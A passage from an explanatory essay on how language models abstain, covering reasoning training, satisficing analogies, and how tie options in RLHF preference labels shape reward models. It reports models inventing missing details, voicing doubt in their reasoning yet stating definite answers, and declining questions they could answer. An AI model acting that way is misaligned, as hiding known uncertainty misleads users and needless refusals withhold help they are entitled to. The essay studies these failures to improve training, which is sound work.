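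The benchmark tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025. They usually declined questions with unknown answers, but were much less reliable on the other groups of questions. Model size made almost no difference, even between Llama models with 8 and 405 billion parameters.

Reasoning training, which teaches a model to write out intermediate steps before answering, made two models worse at abstaining. The share of unanswerable questions they declined fell by an average of 24%. It fell even in mathematics, where such training helps most. One of the models, s1.1, often invented details that the questions left out. Letting it reason at greater length made it more accurate on answerable questions, but no better, and sometimes worse, at declining unanswerable ones.

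This may be because reasoning training usually rewards only answers that a program can verify, which gives models no incentive to abstain. In a separate family of models with a published version from each stage of training, abstention generally improved during the early stages and fell after the stage that used verifiable rewards. The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models represent internally that a problem is unsolvable but don't state this in their answers. A system prompt describing when to abstain helped both reasoning models and ordinary ones.

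Newer open models still have this weakness. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared reasoning and ordinary versions of six models, including Qwen3-32B and Olmo-3.1-32B. The reasoning versions tended to be worse at abstaining and wrote long chains of reasoning about questions they should have declined. The comparison included no leading closed models, so it doesn't show whether they have the same problem. High scores on AA-Omniscience don't show this either, because its questions have known answers.

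### Whether over-abstention is satisficing

Under TruthRL's rewards, "I don't know" is always an acceptable answer, as it can be for a satisficing respondent. It requires no knowledge and earns 0 on every question, so it never loses points. Che and colleagues' models declined questions they could answer, as satisficing theory would predict, and hard questions caused this overuse.

The reasoning models rarely decline to answer. When training rewards only right answers, they guess, much as some Germans gave hasty opinions about invented organisations instead of choosing "don't know".

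But the theory explains people's behaviour by effort, and these rewards don't penalize a model for effort. Declining is easier for a model only in the sense that it is easier to learn, because one sentence avoids the penalty on every hard question, while each right answer helps with few others. The analogy would be closer if training also rewarded shorter reasoning, since declining would then increase the reward by shortening the reasoning.

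The remedies differ too. A survey researcher can shorten the interview or remind people that their answers matter. Models don't get tired, and a larger reward for right answers would hardly affect one that has stopped answering, because it almost never produces an answer to reward. Developers have to change the training before the model stops answering, for example by teaching it to answer first, as KARL does.

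Refusals from a collapsed model may also hide far more knowledge than people's "don't know" answers do. Che and colleagues' model was nearly always right when forced to answer, unlike the people Sturgis and colleagues pressed for a guess. Developers can check for this in any model that often declines by forcing it to answer the questions it declined and counting how many it gets right.

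## Comparing two answers with and without a tie option

The rewards for declining to answer relied on a program that checked each reply against a known answer. Most requests to a chatbot have no answer key, so developers show annotators two answers and ask which is better. They use these choices to train a reward model, which scores any answer, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators can abstain by choosing "tie", but many annotation forms don't include that option.

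### From choices to rewards

Developers usually connect choices to rewards with the Bradley-Terry formula. If answers A and B have rewards that differ by d = r_A − r_B, the probability that an annotator prefers A is

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

With equal rewards the probability is one half, and with a gap of 1 it is 73%. Training minimises cross-entropy, so the fitted probability matches q, the share of annotators who chose A. Solving for the gap gives

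d = log(q / (1 − q)).

Suppose annotators compare two answers to "Who was Cleopatra's father?" One is "Ptolemy XII" and the other is "I think it was Ptolemy XII, but I'm not certain". Both answers are equally accurate. If annotators have to pick one and split 50/50, the gap is 0, and forcing the choice adds noise but does no systematic harm. If 65% pick the confident answer, the gap is log(0.65/0.35), or about 0.62 in favour of confidence.

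Training the chatbot can magnify that gap. Developers penalise the chatbot for moving away from its original behaviour, with β setting the strength of the penalty. In theory, full training multiplies the odds of the confident answer over the hedged one by e^(d/β). With β at 0.1, a common setting, a gap of 0.62 multiplies them by about 490. A chatbot that used to give nine hedged answers for every confident one would then give about 54 confident answers for every hedged one. Real training usually stops short of this optimum, but a modest preference for confident answers among annotators can still remove most hedging. Unless the reward model can detect when the chatbot is likely to be wrong, the hedges will disappear from wrong answers too.

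### Adding a third outcome

In 1967, the statisticians P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper extended the formula to include ties. They reasoned that judges can't perceive very small differences, so a judge declares a tie when the difference she perceives is below a threshold α:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(d − α)))

P(B preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(d + α))

The remaining probability is the chance of a tie. If α is 0, ties never occur and the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. A larger α makes ties more common, and when α is about 1.1, annotators call two equally good answers a tie half the time. During training, each "tie" label pulls the gap towards zero.

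The tie option can show where a lean towards confidence comes from. Suppose half of 100 annotators see no difference between the two answers about Ptolemy XII. A 65/35 split under forced choice could arise because these 50 people split 40/10 while the others split evenly, or the other way round. The table shows the gap that a reward model would learn in each case, with α set at 1.1:

| Who favours the confident answer | Confident / hedged / tie, if offered | Forced choice | Ties dropped | Ties as half-votes | Ties modelled |
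|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who see no difference | 25 / 25 / 50 | 0.62 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| People who see a difference | 40 / 10 / 50 | 0.62 | 1.39 | 0.62 | 0.78 |

In the first case, offering "tie" removes the gap, whatever the developers do with the ties. In the second, the annotators really prefer the confident answer, perhaps because it is shorter, so offering "tie" can't remove the gap. Dropping the ties more than doubles it. Asking "Which is more accurate?" instead of "Which do you prefer?" might move some of those annotators to "tie".

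Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, prove that forced choice shrinks the estimated reward gaps between answers if people who would have chosen "tie" split evenly. With α at 1.1, a small gap shrinks by about a quarter and a large one by at most 0.51. This also weakens useful preferences, such as those for right answers over wrong ones. The shrinkage seems less serious than a bias towards confident answers, because developers could partly compensate for it by lowering β, while no choice of β would reverse the bias.

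### Whether annotators prefer confident answers

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) searched four preference datasets, one of them synthetic, for expressions of certainty and uncertainty. Expressions of uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure", appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%). In pairwise comparisons, hedged texts won 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatically certain ones. Annotators therefore seem to have disliked hedging without favouring displays of confidence.

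This preference is much smaller than the 65/35 split in the example. If "9% less often" means nine percentage points, plain texts won 54.5% of the time and the gap is about 0.18. With β at 0.1, full training would still multiply the odds of a plain answer over a hedged one by about six.

Zhou and colleagues don't describe any control for accuracy, and a writer or model that hedges is often less likely to know the answer, so the annotators may have been right to reject many of the hedged texts. The researchers also used a reward model trained on these datasets to score replies to a prompt asking for the capital of a country. Each reply was only an opening, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, those expressing certainty 0.82 and those expressing uncertainty −1.86. Accuracy can't explain these scores, because the replies contained no answer, but scores for unfinished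 sentences may not carry over to complete ones.

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) provides a better control because it attached high and low confidence scores to the same response. Every reward model tested favoured high confidence, though to different degrees. Replacing human annotators with language models may not avoid the problem. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that most of the five models it tested as judges, including GPT-4o, marked answers down for expressing uncertainty.

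Annotators may also misjudge accuracy. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), researchers instructed a model to be less assertive, then had crowdworkers and experts look for factual errors. Crowdworkers reported more errors in these answers than in the model's ordinary ones, while experts found fewer. The less assertive answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong, and the model refused to answer 24% of the time, up from 3.5%. These differences could explain why the experts found fewer errors, but not why the crowdworkers reported more.

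In a much larger experiment, reported in *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 people a chatbot's answer to a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine, with or without an indicator of the chatbot's confidence or sources. The indicators only slightly changed how accurate people thought the answer was, and the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. People rated single answers, so the experiment doesn't show which of two answers they would choose. But it suggests that developers could reduce annotators' preference for confident answers by giving them a reference answer where one exists.

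Annotators without a preference also may not split evenly. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many labels are non-attitudes, and report that inconsistent answers in two datasets leaned in a particular direction. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Those were judgments of harm, so they don't show which way annotators lean when one answer is hedged.

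### Training with ties kept, dropped or forced

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, compared several ways to handle tied pairs. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO calculates rewards from how far training has changed the model's probabilities. For each Chinese sentence, they generated 32 English translations and scored them with an automatic quality metric. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. To force a choice on a tied pair, they labelled the higher-scoring translation as the winner.

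They then tested the models on new pairs, using the Rao-Kupper formula to decide whether each pair was a tie:

| Tied pairs in training | Clear pairs classified correctly | Tied pairs classified correctly | Average gap on clear pairs | Spread of gaps on tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 87.1% | 33.1% | 8.2 | 13.2 |
| Forced | 72.0% | 62.1% | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Modelled as ties | 74.5% | 71.7% | 2.9 | 1.3 |

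(The spread is the standard deviation. These results are for β = 0.1.)

The model trained without tied pairs strongly preferred one translation in most tied pairs, although the two translations had nearly equal scores. Dropping "neither" labels from true/false data carries the same risk. If a confident and a hedged answer are equally good, a reward model trained without ties could score either one much higher than the other.

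Dropping ties produced better translations than forcing a winner, which helps explain why developers drop them. Modelling ties produced translations about as good as dropping them, and kept the model closer to its original behaviour. But an automatic score picked both the ties and the forced winners, so the experiment can't show what happens when people who see no difference between two answers favour the more confident one.

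Liu and colleagues also had no ties labelled by people, so they asked two language models to judge which pairs of answers were equally good in a dataset of more than 160,000 comparisons. One model labelled 847 pairs as ties (about 0.5%) and the other labelled 3,553 (about 2%). Training with modelled ties worked better than ordinary DPO when ties made up most of the training data, but at their natural frequency ties were too rare to make much difference.

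People declare ties more often than language models, at least on other data. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models. For a typical pair of models, 11.4% of votes were ties, rising to 21.1% when the two models were almost evenly matched. This fits Rao and Kupper's assumption that ties are most common when the difference is small. If language models do declare fewer ties than people, developers who use them as annotators will get something close to forced choice even when "tie" is an option.

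How ties are handled doesn't always matter. *RENEW* (2026) trained models of simulated puzzles and either dropped tied pairs or gave each option a target of 0.5. The differences between the two methods were small and inconsistent. In that experiment, a program identified the ties exactly, so no annotator's slight preference could affect the labels.

None of these experiments offered "tie" to a random subset of human annotators and then trained separate reward models on the labels from each group. Developers can still check a finished reward model for unwanted gaps in its scores. *RewardBench 2* (2025) includes questions with several correct answers, and tests whether the score gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. A developer could add hedged versions of correct answers to this kind of test. "Ptolemy XII" and "probably Ptolemy XII" should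 get similar scores, both well above the score for "Ptolemy XI".

### The rating scales that laboratories publish

Meta's annotators for Llama 2, released in 2023, had to pick the better of two answers and then rate it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better / unsure". The last rating covers both a tiny preference and no opinion, much as "neither agree nor disagree" does. Meta used the ratings to require a larger gap between the two answers' rewards when the preference was stronger. The lowest rating required no extra gap, but the loss still pushed the reward model to score the picked answer higher. If unsure annotators tended to pick the more confident answer, that tendency still affected the rewards.

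Chen and colleagues report that Meta's DPO training for Llama 3 used only pairs where annotators rated one answer "better" or "significantly better". This excludes guesses, but also slight preferences. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) discarded even more, keeping 1,220 of 3,600 comparisons. Its labels came from a rule that ranked abstaining above answering whenever the supplied documents didn't contain the answer, so the reward model learned to favour abstention in those cases, whatever annotators might have thought of the response's style.

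*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trains reward models on every level of a graded scale, including a middle level for answers that are about equal or that the annotator can't choose between. Like Meta's lowest rating, that level combines two different reports. The form in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) offers "tie" for two equally good answers and a separate "both bad / cannot judge". This is an improvement, but "both bad" is a judgment about the answers and would be more useful as its own option.

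Developers also need to keep ties separate from disagreement. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that a shared "tie" shows indifference, whereas a split vote can show that people want different things. Half-votes and soft labels both hide the difference between a unanimous tie and an even split, because the gap is 0 in either case.

### Whether a tie option loses weak preferences

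One reason to omit the tie option is that an annotator who slightly prefers one answer may choose "tie" to save effort, which is called satisficing. Developers then lose a real preference, and many weak preferences can add up to useful information even if each label is unreliable.

In a small test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared chatbot answers on a scale that included "about the same", which they chose in 148 of 821 judgments. Ten participants repeated some of their comparisons three days later. They preferred the same answer again in 17 of 29 cases (59%) when they had first called it slightly better, and in 34 of 46 (74%) when they had called it much better.

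A 59% repeat rate may look almost worthless, but it understates how much the labels could contain. If a person favours one answer with probability p each time, independently, she makes the same choice twice with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

This equals 0.59 when p is about 0.71. Labels that are correct 71% of the time would be well worth collecting. With only 29 comparisons, though, the true repeat rate could easily be 50%, which would mean slight preferences were no better than chance. The researchers trained and tested their reward model only on the stronger preferences.

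A summarisation experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests that weak preferences can harm ordinary DPO training. The training data contained pairs of summaries, each with a labelled winner. For each prompt, the researchers used a trained model to find the pair with the smallest reward gap. Training without these pairs, about 15% of the total, produced better summaries. The removed preferences may still have been meaningful, since the gaps could have been small because the model had failed to learn what annotators liked about the winners.

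Offering "slightly better" beside "tie" lets annotators record weak preferences, though some will still choose "tie" to save effort. Developers can recover more of these preferences by recording the tie first and then asking which answer the annotator would pick if she had to. Liu and colleagues use this two-step procedure in their theory and assume that the second choices split evenly. Developers could test that assumption by giving real annotators pairs that differ only in hedging. If the second choices favour the confident answer, developers should train on the ties and leave out the second choices.
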